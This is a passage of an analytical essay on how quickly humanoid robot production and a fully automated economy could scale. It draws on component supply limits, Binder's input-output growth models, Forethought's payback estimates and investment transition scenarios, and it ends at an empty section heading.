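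Humanoid makers have a mixed record on their targets. The American company Agility Robotics planned to build 10,000 humanoids a year at its RoboFab factory in Oregon. Denain and Rivière put the factory's actual output at 150 to 500. CGTN puts 2025 shipments by Agility, Figure and Tesla at 150 to 500 each.

China's UBTECH, by contrast, has raised its 2026 shipment target for Walker S factory humanoids from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. Its market shares in Counterpoint's data imply about 4,100 humanoids of all kinds by the end of September. But that total includes a new line of lifelike robots for reception desks and exhibitions, so UBTECH may still be well short of its Walker S target.

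The car maker BYD has the largest plan. It intends to put more than 20,000 of its own humanoids into its factories in 2026, according to 潮新闻. But BYD was not among Counterpoint's top five makers in the first nine months of that year, and all the makers outside the top five together shipped only about 5,500. Either BYD was far behind its plan or Counterpoint does not count robots that a company builds for its own use. Renault has a more cautious plan, with ten humanoids at work by the end of 2026 and 350 by the end of 2027, Centrum.cz reports.

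The companies that missed their targets may have been able to build more robots. Agility, for example, may have lacked buyers. The record is better evidence that few customers yet want humanoids for productive work than that factories cannot make them.

### The parts that would run out first

If robots became useful enough to sell in the millions, makers would soon run short of some components. Denain and Rivière compared the number of each part in a humanoid with the number the world makes each year. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are plentiful. A million humanoids a year would need less than 0.1% of the cameras the world already makes.

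Reducers would be the tightest constraint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, or torque. A reducer is a precision gearbox that lowers the speed and raises the torque, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers.

The most limited types are planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one, and cycloidal reducers, in which a disc with a lobed edge rolls around inside a ring. Planetary reducers suit joints that carry heavy loads, such as the thighs, and cycloidal reducers are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. At six planetary and four cycloidal reducers per humanoid, either supply would be enough for 500,000 robots.

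| Component | Humanoids a year that current world output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers (compact gears for wrists and fingers) | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure the angle of a joint | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a push or pull | 1,500,000 |
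| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

These ceilings assume that humanoid makers could buy the entire world supply. Industrial arms use many of the same reducers, so building 500,000 humanoids in a year would leave few for new arms. The ceiling would be higher for a humanoid with fewer joints, which would need fewer gears. In 2025 the ceiling was about 30 times actual humanoid output. After the growth of 2026 it is closer to nine times, and at the current pace of growth, output would reach it in about two years.

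Dexterous hands would lower the ceiling, because the robot in this calculation has fairly simple hands. Denain and Rivière count about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand of the current version of Tesla's Optimus. They say each robot might need at least three times as many reducers if the industry moved towards such designs. Their ceilings imply about 22 reducers per humanoid today, 12 of them strain wave gears. If the total tripled to 66 and all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, each robot would need 56 of that type, and the current supply of 12 million a year would be enough for only about 210,000 robots. Even this may be optimistic, because finger gears are much smaller than the ones most suppliers make.

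Some other hand designs pull the fingers with cables, and Global Times' *China’s hidden robotics engine* (2026) reports that one of these needs 15 or 16 small motors. Many jobs in warehouses and light manufacturing don't require fingers. Makers also seem to be selling many robots without elaborate hands. AgiBot built its 20,000th robot in September 2026, while its hand-making spin-off had produced just over 15,000 dexterous hands, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). That is enough for 7,500 two-handed robots, although AgiBot may also buy hands from other suppliers.

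Reducer output can grow, probably quickly. Makers have to cut the gears to within micrometres, but they do not need the clean rooms or nanometre precision of a chip factory. Chinese firms are already taking business from established Japanese suppliers by accepting lower profits and working close to their customers. Denain and Rivière treat a doubling by 2028 and a quadrupling by 2030 as reasonable minimums. They consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. A 30-fold rise between 2025 and 2030 would mean roughly doubling output every year.

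Manufacturers of other goods have started making robot parts. Global Times describes a producer of vacuum-cleaner motors that now makes motors for robot hands, and a manufacturer of heated towel rails that has a contract for load-bearing joint parts. Robot parts are still a small part of such companies' business. At Jiangsu Leili, a large motor company, revenue from robot parts more than doubled in a year but was only 0.77% of sales in the first half of 2026. Some parts also still come mostly from a few companies. According to MERICS, one German and two Japanese companies supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning.

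### Millions a year or a billion

Denain and Rivière combined these limits in a scenario for the end of 2030. They suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, when humanoid output has reached about 200,000 a year, and that demand becomes almost unlimited. They also assume that people still do the building. They offer the 2027 date only to make the timing concrete, and nothing in the factory trials of 2026 suggests that such a leap is that close.

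Much of 2028 would be spent building factories and expanding the supply of parts. They consider output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Making more than 15 million a year would require unusual luck with reducers and, probably, giving the robots simple hands. Their central estimate for quadrupeds, which need fewer small gears, is 8 to 15 million a year.

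"Clearly achievable" seems too confident. Even 1.5 million would mean nearly doubling output every year for three years, and 5 million would mean multiplying it by 2.9 each year, slightly faster than American fighter production grew in the Second World War. But the humanoid industry would start tiny and could draw on a huge one. Ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with perhaps 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. China alone could easily supply that many workers.

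Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reaches a number about a hundred times larger in *How quickly could robots scale up?* He starts from the car industry, which makes about 90 million vehicles a year. At 1,500 kg each, that is 135 billion kg of machinery, enough for 1.7 billion humanoids weighing about 80 kg each. Todd assumes that converted car plants would be only half as efficient, which leaves about 840 million robots a year, and he rounds this to a billion. He thinks reaching that rate might take less than five years.

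The result depends on measuring car plants by the weight of their output. The other rows of this table use Denain and Rivière's figures for floor space and gears.

| What limits production | Calculation | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg, then halved | about 840 million |
| Factory floor space | 90 million cars, at 0.1 cars or 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot | about 80 million |
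| Reducers | 3 million planetary reducers ÷ 6 | 500,000 |

A car weighs as much as about 19 humanoid robots, but the factory floor space that produces one car could produce only roughly one robot. This is because assembly work depends more on a machine's number of parts than on its weight. A humanoid has dozens of motors, gears and sensors in an 80 kg body, and workers or machines have to fit, wire and test each one. The estimate of one robot per car may still be too high, because it assumes that RoboFab could reach 60% of its target, and the factory's real output per square foot has been at least 12 times lower.

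The shortfall is even larger for reducers, because the car industry makes hardly any precision robot gears. A billion humanoids a year would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current output. To reach that in five years, reducer makers would have to double production every five and a half months. American synthetic rubber production grew that fast in wartime, but from almost nothing. Car makers and their suppliers cut large numbers of gears for ordinary gearboxes, and some of that machinery could probably make simple reducers, so the limit on robot production is higher than today's reducer output implies.

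A commenter on Todd's post argued that final assembly is rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on whole regions of suppliers, the commenter wrote, and a robot with many precise joints would also need lengthy calibration before it left the factory. The commenter expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. Todd called his figures order-of-magnitude estimates, asked people with manufacturing experience to check them, and warned that a particular sensor or other part might run short. He noted that if car plants proved unsuitable, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years, with output doubling every year.

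Todd's calculation is more useful as a check on bulk materials than as a forecast. The car industry already shapes enough metal and plastic for hundreds of millions of robots a year, so it would be a long time before a shortage of either stopped the expansion. The number of precision parts available determines how quickly the expansion could begin. If output reached 5 to 10 million robots a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled annually, it would pass a billion a year in 2037 or 2038. That is about ten years after the imagined breakthrough, at the fast end of Lee's range. Output would reach that level sooner if the robots could make reducers and build factories themselves.

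## How fast an automated economy could reproduce its own capital

If robots could make reducers, build factories and run mines, the pace of expansion would depend on how long a full set of industrial equipment takes to produce another. Forethought's 2025 note gives two rough estimates of that time.

### Payback time and doubling time

Forethought estimates that the capital in American factories could double in about two years. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of capital, and dividing the capital by the yearly value added gives 2.1 years. (Forethought's note gives these figures in billions, which must be a slip, since American agriculture alone had $880 billion of fixed assets that year, according to Bureau of Economic Analysis data in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*.)

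That figure is the payback time, the time capital takes to produce its own value. Doubling takes less time, because equipment built in the first few months can help build the rest. If factories reinvest all their output continuously, their capital grows at 2.6 ÷ 5.4, or 0.48 a year, and doubles in 1.4 years. More generally, the doubling time is 0.693 times the payback time, as long as nothing wears out and new equipment starts work at once. Wear of 7% a year would raise the doubling time to 1.7 years.

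Forethought lowers its estimate of the doubling time from two years to roughly one or less. It expects round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of labour, and it thinks skilled management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Most of the reduction comes from the management factor, which is much harder to check than the 2022 statistics. Actual manufacturers also reinvest little. In 2022 they spent $314 billion on buildings and equipment, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2022 ACES Summary*, or about 12% of the value they added.

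Forethought's other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, as well as the most productive people, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought raises this to one to two years, mainly to account for building new factories quickly instead of renting space in old ones. It then lowers the result to about a year or less, because robot makers would no longer pay people for design and management. It gives this method less weight than the factory comparison.

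The payback time at today's wages is a poor guide to how fast an automated economy could physically grow. The $240,000 is the price of labour in an economy short of workers. As robots multiplied, that price would fall and the payback time would lengthen, even though each robot would take no more steel or machine time to build. Shulman pointed out that the payback time also leaves out the factories and suppliers that would have to expand along with the robots.

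A related weakness of the factory comparison is that it applies the manufacturing ratio to the mines, power plants and railways that supply the factories, some of which need far more capital. It also includes makers of food and clothing, whose products can't be used to build factories. A better calculation would follow goods from industry to industry, as von Neumann's model does.

### Von Neumann's model with two goods

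Imagine an economy that makes only materials and machines, with free robots doing all the work. The numbers are invented.

- A machine in a materials plant produces 5 tonnes a year, but the plant uses up 1 tonne of this itself.
- A machine in a machine works produces one new machine a year, which takes 4 tonnes of materials.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

The economy starts with 100 machines, and a planner has to divide them between the two industries.

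| Machines in materials plants | Machines in machine works | Tonnes available | New machines | Growth after wear | What goes to waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 160 | 40 | 30% | 20 machines stand idle |
| 50 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 40% | nothing |
| 60 | 40 | 240 | 40 | 30% | 80 tonnes pile up |

With an equal split, the materials plants supply exactly what the machine works need. Ten of the 50 new machines replace those that wore out, and 40 add to the stock. If the planner keeps dividing the machines equally, the output of both goods grows by 40% a year indefinitely. Any other split gives slower growth, because one good runs short while the other goes to waste. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, the economy's maximum growth rate is 0.40 a year, compounded continuously, and it doubles every 1.7 years.

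Growth is slower if the economy must also build its robots, especially if they take a lot of effort to build. Suppose every machine needs one robot to run it, robots wear out as fast as machines, and each robot takes a tenth as much material and machine time to build as a machine. The economy can then make about 45 machine-and-robot pairs a year instead of 50 machines, and growth falls from 40% to 35%. If a robot took as much effort to build as a machine, the economy could make only 25 pairs a year. Ten of them would replace worn-out pairs, leaving growth of 15%.

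An actual economy has hundreds of goods, but each must balance in the same way. Whatever an industry produces, other industries use it up, replace worn-out capital with it or add it to their capital. In symbols:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of outputs, one for each industry. A is the input-output table, which gives the amount of each good that an industry uses up per unit of its output. B gives the capital an industry needs per unit of output, D gives the yearly replacement of worn-out capital, and g is the growth rate shared by all industries.

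In the example, the economy makes 5 tonnes of materials for every new machine. Making both in a year takes two machines, one in each industry. The equation for machines is 1 = (0.1 × 2) + (0.4 × 2), where the first term is replacement and the second is growth. With hundreds of industries, a computer has to find the growth rate, g. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that one growth rate and one mix of outputs will satisfy all the equations with every industry producing something.

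### From two goods to 398 industries

In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder solves this equation for the United States. He uses the Bureau of Economic Analysis's 2017 input-output tables, arranged into 398 sectors. For capital and wear, he uses the bureau's records of about 60 types of asset, from trucks to warehouses. He leaves out foreign trade and at first assumes that labour is free.

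If equipment runs only as much as it does today, the maximum growth rate is 0.61 a year, a doubling time of 1.1 years. This is faster than the 0.48 from Forethought's factory figures, probably in part because the fastest-growing economy concentrates on industries that need little capital, such as construction. Construction firms owned $458 billion of fixed assets in 2022, according to CEIC, less than a tenth of what manufacturers owned.

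The economy that grows at this maximum rate has a very different mix of industries from today's. The table shows each industry's share of total output, at current prices and with the cost of robots and computers included.

| Industry | Share today | Share at the maximum growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
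| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

It would take years to build up an economy in which the machinery industry's share is 16 times what it is now. However, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* shows that an automated sector would eventually grow at the maximum rate, however small a share of GDP investors put into it at the start.

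The result depends heavily on utilisation. The Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in an emergency, running around the clock except for maintenance. At that level, Binder's growth rate with free labour rises from 0.61 to 0.85. If every plant ran all 168 hours of the week, it would reach 1.38. He expects a robot economy to fall between these two levels, because robots could service machines faster than people do, but cutting tools would still wear out and equipment would still have to cool.

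The 168-hour figure is a theoretical limit. Construction equipment, for example, runs about 40 hours a week today and would have to run more than four times as long. Binder also assumes that a machine wears out at the same rate however heavily it is used. If wear rose in proportion to output, the emergency rate would be about 0.025 lower and the 168-hour rate about 0.09 lower.

### Paying for robots and computers

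The robots and computers that replace workers also have to be produced, so Binder adds two industries to the 398, one making robots and one running data centres. Each robot body in his model costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers, because it works around the clock. The software that controls it runs on data-centre servers, which cost $425,000 each, including buildings, cooling and power equipment. Binder calculates that one server does the work of about 130 people, using the researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that a computer doing a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second could probably match a human brain.

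At the wages Binder assumes, a server would pay for itself in about two and a half weeks, even sooner than the robot. An economy full of robots and servers would still take most of a year to double, because it would also have to double its steel mills, power lines and factory buildings. Adding the cost of robots and computers lowers the emergency growth rate only from 0.85 to 0.79.

Binder tested the effect of making robot bodies ten times as expensive and assuming that replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing. The emergency rate fell by about two-fifths, to 0.46, so doubling took 1.5 years instead of about 11 months. With plants running only as much as they do today, it took 2.1 years. Growth this fast would still be unprecedented. However, Binder's later essay states that a tenfold increase in these costs would not significantly affect the growth rate, which is hard to reconcile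 with this result.

A tenfold margin leaves room for robots much worse than the ones he assumes, such as a $75,000 robot that works at a quarter of a person's speed, but not for robots that stand idle for most of the year, like those in the ZhaoFeng trial. The margin for computing is also smaller than it sounds, because Carlsmith's plausible range runs up to a hundred times his central figure. At that level, replacing a dollar of yearly wages would take about $5 of data-centre capital, while manufacturing uses $2 of capital per dollar of value added. Binder expects the true figure to be well below Carlsmith's central one, because software built for a specific task can need much less computing than a brain.

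He then makes two more adjustments that lower the growth rate. He doubles the capital that mining needs, to allow for poorer ores and a move away from fossil fuels. He also accounts for the delay before new capital starts work, which averages one month for equipment and six months for structures. The table shows the annual growth rate after each step.

| Included in the calculation | Today's utilisation | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
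|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Plus robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Plus delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Plus consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Before accounting for consumption, the economy doubles in 1.2 years at emergency utilisation and in about 9 months at 168 hours a week. Running plants without a break adds more to the growth rate than robots, mining and delays together subtract from it. How intensively an automated economy could use its equipment therefore matters more than what its robots would cost.

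### When people consume part of the output

The rates before the last row assume that people consume nothing from the automated economy. To allow for consumption, Binder uses a rule that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey, in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later:

growth rate = (maximum growth rate − discount rate) ÷ η

The discount rate is how much less the planner values consumption for each year it is delayed, either out of impatience or because a disaster might prevent it. The parameter η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is high, the planner sees little point in making a rich future richer and lets people consume more now. Most published estimates of η are between 1 and 2.

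Binder's results match a discount rate of about 10% and an η of about 1.5. With these values, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.32 a year at emergency utilisation, doubling in 2.2 years, and at 0.57 a year if plants ran 168 hours a week, doubling in 1.2 years. If plants ran no harder than they do today, it would double in three years. With the same discount rate and emergency utilisation, the doubling time would be 1.4 years if η were 1 and 2.8 years if it were 2.

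Binder instead assumes that the economy reinvests half its output, which gives a doubling time of 20 months. This implies a maximum growth rate of about 0.83 per year, towards the upper end of his range. He adds that the goods and services going to people would also double every 20 months, so reinvestment would not require them to live poorly for long.

No planner would actually make this choice. Binder thinks competition would push reinvestment up, because those who save more soon outgrow everyone else. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, the other would be about twice as large after two years. That is a strong incentive for military rivals but a weaker one for families deciding whether to buy a bigger house, and those families may be able to influence the reinvestment rate by voting. The Ramsey rates are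 best read as an illustration, because they depend on preferences that nobody has observed in an economy growing so fast, while the rest of the calculation uses measured quantities.

### Other countries

To check that the result is not peculiar to the United States, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using international tables with only 45 sectors. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies report profits they earned elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data look faulty. The other 16 have an average growth rate of 0.54 a year, the same as the US rate in this data. Germany is the slowest at 0.39, which means doubling in 1.8 years, and France is the fastest at 0.68, which means doubling in one year.

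It is unlikely that French industry could reproduce itself 70% faster than German industry, since the two countries use very similar machines. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what each economy specialises in and how its statisticians value old capital. The comparison shows that the American figure is ordinary for a rich country, but it also suggests that any single country's figure could be wrong by about a third.

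The comparison leaves out China, which makes nearly all the world's humanoid robots and would be an obvious place for a rapid build-out. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder says he could not find detailed enough tables for developing countries. He suspects their growth rates would be higher because their industries use more labour and less capital. That is plausible for workshops with few machines, but it may not apply to China's newest factories, which are highly automated.

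### How reliable the estimates are

None of these calculations has been peer-reviewed. Forethought's is a research note, and Binder's are in a series of forum posts. Binder revised Part 1 on 9 May 2026 to make the robot and computing sectors more realistic, which lowered the growth rates moderately. He also notes that the appendices, which contain the equations and the OECD comparison, relied heavily on AI assistance and are less polished than the main text. A commenter on Part 3 reported a cruder estimate, also unreviewed, that a machine shop with human staff would take about a year to duplicate its own equipment. This is a useful check because it uses a different approach.

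Binder assumes that each industry needs the same inputs per unit of output as it did in 2017. He regards this as cautious, because firms chose their production methods when workers were expensive, and an economy with cheap robots could choose methods that need less capital. The assumption is less cautious as the economy grows, because it implies that doubling every input always doubles output, even though the best sites for ports, dams and factories are limited.

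The tables also measure goods in dollars, while growth depends on physical things. This makes little difference for electricity, because one kilowatt-hour is much like another. It matters more for machinery, because a million dollars' worth of packaging machines counts the same as a million dollars' worth of machine tools, but only the machine tools can make more machines. An economy devoted to growth would buy a different mix of machinery from the one behind the 2017 averages, and that mix might take more or less capital to produce.

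The value of old equipment could introduce a larger error. American statistics record capital at its depreciated value, so a press halfway through its life may appear at half the price of a new one. If it still works at full speed, the statistics understate the capital needed to produce its output, and an expanding economy has to pay for new presses. In the extreme case, where all machines work perfectly until they are scrapped and are on average half depreciated, the true capital requirement would be twice the recorded one. The same statistics would then also count wear that has not yet reduced output, which partly offsets the error. But when an economy is growing by half or more each year, the cost of new equipment matters much more than wear. Most machines probably lie between this extreme and the steady decline assumed in the statistics, so the maximum growth rate could be noticeably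 lower than Binder calculates.

Broad averages can also hide a part that is unusually hard to make. Binder's capital data cover only about 70 industries, so he gives each of the 398 sectors the average capital intensity of a larger group. His robot industry is also an average, weighted 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. Precision reducers therefore count as ordinary machinery, and their current shortage does not appear.

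This has a limited effect on the steady growth rate, because the calculation assumes an economy that already has the right number of reducer factories. A shortage today affects how long it takes to get there. A hidden part would lower the steady rate only if making it took far more capital or time than the average suggests. If one such part accounted for 1% of all capital but actually needed ten times as much, total capital requirements would rise by 9%, which would slow growth only slightly. A part that takes years to make, however much money investors spend, would be a more serious obstacle.

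Everything else depends on the assumption of full automation. Other economists' models support the idea that it would greatly speed up growth. Trammell and Korinek find that this result is robust even when machines take over only production, but that automating research alone might not be enough. Epoch AI is more cautious in *Explosive Growth from AI*, calling the theoretical argument strong but not conclusive because something other than a shortage of labour may also be limiting growth today.

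Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. Full automation would probably make fast growth physically possible, as he says, but high consumption or regulation could still keep growth slow.

Almost complete automation can give a very different result from full automation. If every new machine in the two-good economy needed a year of checking by a human inspector, and there were only 100 inspectors, the economy would still grow by 40% a year until it had 200 machines and was making 100 more each year. Output could then rise no further. The stock of machines would grow ever more slowly and stop at 1,000, when the 100 new machines a year would only replace those wearing out.

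## Moving from today's economy to one built for growth

Even with full automation, the United States could not immediately grow at the maximum rate, because it makes too little machinery and metal. Its existing capital is also the wrong kind for rapid growth. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2025) put all fixed assets, including houses, at $91.5 trillion at the end of 2024, of which $73.5 trillion was structures. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Private and Government Fixed Assets* (2025) put non-residential equipment at only $10.6 trillion, including delivery vans, hospital scanners and office computers as well as machine tools.

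### A small automated sector in a large economy

A simple model gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose investors put a fixed share of GDP, s, into a new automated sector every year. The sector also reinvests everything it produces, so its capital, K, would grow at a rate g without any outside money. If the output of the existing economy, Y, stays constant, then:

yearly increase in K = gK + sY

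Starting from nothing, the sector's capital after t years is:

K = (sY ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If a dollar of yearly output takes k dollars of capital, this happens when K reaches kY, so:

time to first doubling = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + kg ÷ s)

Dividing the Federal Reserve's $91.5 trillion by a GDP of about $29 trillion gives a k of roughly 3. The table uses this value with two growth rates, one close to Binder's maximum and the other half as high.

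| Share of GDP invested in the automated sector | First doubling if g = 0.6 | First doubling if g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 years | 6.9 years |
| 4% | 6.4 years | 10.5 years |
| 1% | 8.7 years | 15 years |
| 0.1% | 12.5 years | 23 years |

The share invested matters fairly little, because the sector's own growth soon adds far more than outside investment does. At the higher growth rate, cutting investment to a tenth delays the doubling by less than four years.

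Binder treats 13% of US GDP as a rough ceiling, since private investors now spend that share on structures, equipment and housing. But much of this spending replaces worn-out capital, so the old economy would shrink instead of staying constant if all of it went into automated factories. The share investors could divert without running down existing plant may be closer to 4%.

Setting k at 3 has the opposite effect and makes the transition look too slow, because 3 is an average for an economy full of houses and offices. A sector that grows 60% a year by reinvesting its output must produce at least 60 cents a year per dollar of capital, so its k cannot exceed 1.67. With k at 1.67 and 13% of GDP invested, the first doubling takes 3.6 years.

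The formula also assumes that investors can always buy the machines they need. In practice, machine-tool makers' order books fill up long before investors run out of money.

### Binder's transition model

To account for such shortages, Binder modelled the transition with 71 industries, using the 2017 American tables. At each moment, a planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to add more. No industry can produce more than its existing capital allows. New capital can come only from what remains after industries have used their inputs, replaced worn-out equipment and supplied consumers. In the basic version, consumption and net exports stay at today's level.

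The planner needs a goal, such as producing as much electricity or as many shoes as possible by some distant date. The choice hardly affects the result, because of what economists call the turnpike theorem. A planner who wants shoes in twenty years should first build the fastest-growing mix of industries and switch to shoe factories near the end, just as a driver usually does best to take the motorway for most of a long journey, even if reaching it requires a detour.

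In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, and construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities take the longest because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder uses utilities to measure the size of the whole economy because everything else needs energy.

| Assumptions | Utilities output doubles | Quadruples | Reaches eight times today's level |
|---|---|---|---|
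| Free labour, today's utilisation | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots and computers included, today's utilisation | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Robots and computers included, emergency utilisation | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

Later doublings come faster because by then the economy has roughly the right mix of industries. At emergency utilisation, the second doubling takes 1.4 years and the third takes 1.1.

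The 2.4-year figure is too optimistic as a forecast. It depends on plants running around the clock from the start, which would take many extra workers before there were robots to do the job, and on new capital producing immediately. American machine tools stayed scarce for two years after 1940 despite urgent military orders, so machinery output seems unlikely to double within months.

Binder therefore adds a construction lag before new capital starts producing. He also lets people consume part of the growing output, as long as consumption never falls below today's level. The next table combines the two changes, still at emergency utilisation.

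| Maximum share of GDP invested | No lag | Half-year average lag | One-year average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | doubles in 2.6 years, quadruples in 4.5 | 4.3 and 6.6 | 5.8 and 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8 and 6.6 | 5.3 and 8.5 | 6.7 and more than 10 |

He thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years, but that depends on a large rise in investment. If 20% of GDP is invested, close to today's share, the doubling takes almost six years in the model, even without a lag. A 30% share is ordinary for a fast-growing country, but even China, which has invested over 40% of its GDP for about two decades, has not reached 50%.

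In the model, investing more than about 70% of GDP brings no further gain because the machinery and construction industries can't expand any faster. The planner also gains little by dismantling existing buildings. Even if builders could recover an unrealistically large part of the value of old shops and offices, utilities output would double at most a few months sooner. People still use most of these buildings, and a house contains little that is useful in a factory.

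The robot numbers in Binder's model are high but not absurd. At emergency utilisation, the stock passes 20 million around the fourth year. Denain and Rivière consider output of 5 to 10 million robots a year plausible three years after a breakthrough. If output reached that level and then doubled in the following year, the total would be about 12 to 22 million, which puts Binder's figure near the top of the range.

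Binder acknowledges that two other simplifications bias the model in opposite directions. The model assumes mature automation and a planner who redirects capital immediately, which makes the transition look too fast because real investors and builders would need time to learn. It also starts with an economy like today's, which could make the transition look too slow if AI companies and robot makers had already spent years expanding the relevant industries by the time full automation arrived.

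### Directing human workers with AI

Some of that earlier expansion could come without robots. Forethought describes a stage in which AI systems direct human workers. Each worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone so the AI could watch the work and give advice in real time. The AI could also use the recordings to improve a factory's methods and to coordinate crews on large projects. This would require better AI but no new machinery, so it could begin sooner than a robot build-out.

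Forethought estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. It arrives at this by multiplying three gains and rounding down from twelve:

- Workers become twice as productive. Studies of variation within firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Better-run organisations triple output, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
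- Twice as many people do manual work, as AI takes over office jobs.

These gains overlap because successful firms tend to hire better workers, so part of the threefold gap between firms comes from the twofold gap between workers. Successful firms may also have better machines or a well-known brand that lets them charge more, and advising a weaker firm's workers would not give it either one.

Multiplying the gains also assumes that machines and materials keep up with the labour. Suppose output rises by 0.6% for every 1% increase in effective labour while the stock of machines stays the same. Doubling both the number of workers and their productivity would then quadruple effective labour but multiply output by only 2.3. The full threefold gain from better organisation would bring output to about seven times its original level, while a twofold gain would bring it to 4.6 times. Steelworks and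 many chemical plants already run around the clock, so extra workers there would have little idle equipment to use.

There is experimental evidence that better management helps, though on a much smaller scale. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom, Benn Eifert, Aprajit Mahajan and colleagues gave free management consulting to a randomly chosen group of Indian textile plants. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year compared with the other plants. An AI that watched every worker all day could presumably do better than a few consultants, but a threefold gain is far larger than 17%.

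Moving office workers into factories would also take time. Training new workers slowed American aircraft makers in the Second World War. AI instruction might shorten such training, but former accountants would probably not work as well as the best machinists for some time.

A tenfold increase therefore looks too high for rich countries, at least while they rely on their existing factories and equipment. Poorer countries could gain more because the gap between typical and best practice is wider there, although bad roads and unreliable power account for some of that gap. Even a 50% gain would be useful in machine-tool factories, whose limited output delays the start of the transition.

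### Who would pay, and what would happen to prices

In Binder's model, the planner assigns steel and labour to new factories. Private investors would have to buy both from an economy that already has uses for most of its resources. Binder expects these investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. A robot maker that can earn back the cost of a machine tool in a year can pay far more for it than a furniture maker that needs ten years.

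Physical goods would therefore become more expensive before they became cheaper. Higher prices would make it worthwhile to restart idle factories and add shifts, and Binder thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. Interest rates would probably rise too, because builders of automated plants would compete with home buyers and ordinary firms to borrow money. Houses and cars could become less affordable for several years, even while the economy grew quickly.

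Existing savings would have to pay for the first factories, but profits could pay for more of the later ones. Ricardo Caballero (2026) models this process in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*. In his model, AI capital shifts income towards its owners, who save a larger share of their income than workers do. The extra saving eventually lowers interest rates, which makes a large capital stock sustainable. A country could thus reach a high rate of investment without most households cutting their spending.

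In Caballero's model, an economy with little AI capital does not reach a higher level of capital if investors price assets rationally. Investors must for a time expect higher returns than the facts justify. The transition succeeds only if they build enough before they discover the mistake. Share prices then fall, but the economy settles at the higher level of capital. The owners of capital pay for the surge in investment and bear the losses when prices fall. Wages end up higher, although workers receive a smaller share of total income.

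This is a theoretical result, and it depends on how Caballero represents saving and beliefs. Investors would need less optimism to fund a technology that visibly paid for itself in months. Still, private investors may not finance the transition even if the end state would be profitable, as the reluctance of American aircraft firms in 1940 showed.

Adding capital quickly also brings extra expenses, such as overtime, rushed orders and disruption to existing work. Economists call these adjustment costs and usually assume that the cost per machine rises with the pace of investment. Forethought applies the same reasoning to robots. Doubling their number in five months would mean building factories in weeks instead of a year or two, which would add a very large cost if it were possible at all. Forethought expects little extra cost if doubling takes two years.

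An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Without adjustment costs, an economy that can spend 67 cents a year on new capital for every dollar of capital it already has, and loses 7 cents to wear, would grow by 60% a year. Suppose instead that installation adds 5% to the price of new capital when investment equals a tenth of the capital stock, and that this surcharge rises in proportion to the rate of investment. The 67 cents would then buy only 53 cents' worth of capital, and growth would fall to 46%.

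Published estimates of adjustment costs differ by more than a factor of ten, and they come from firms growing far more slowly than the economy considered here. Automation might almost eliminate some of these costs, such as training staff. Others overlap with the construction lags already in Binder's model, so subtracting both in full would count the same delay twice.

### What the data-centre boom shows

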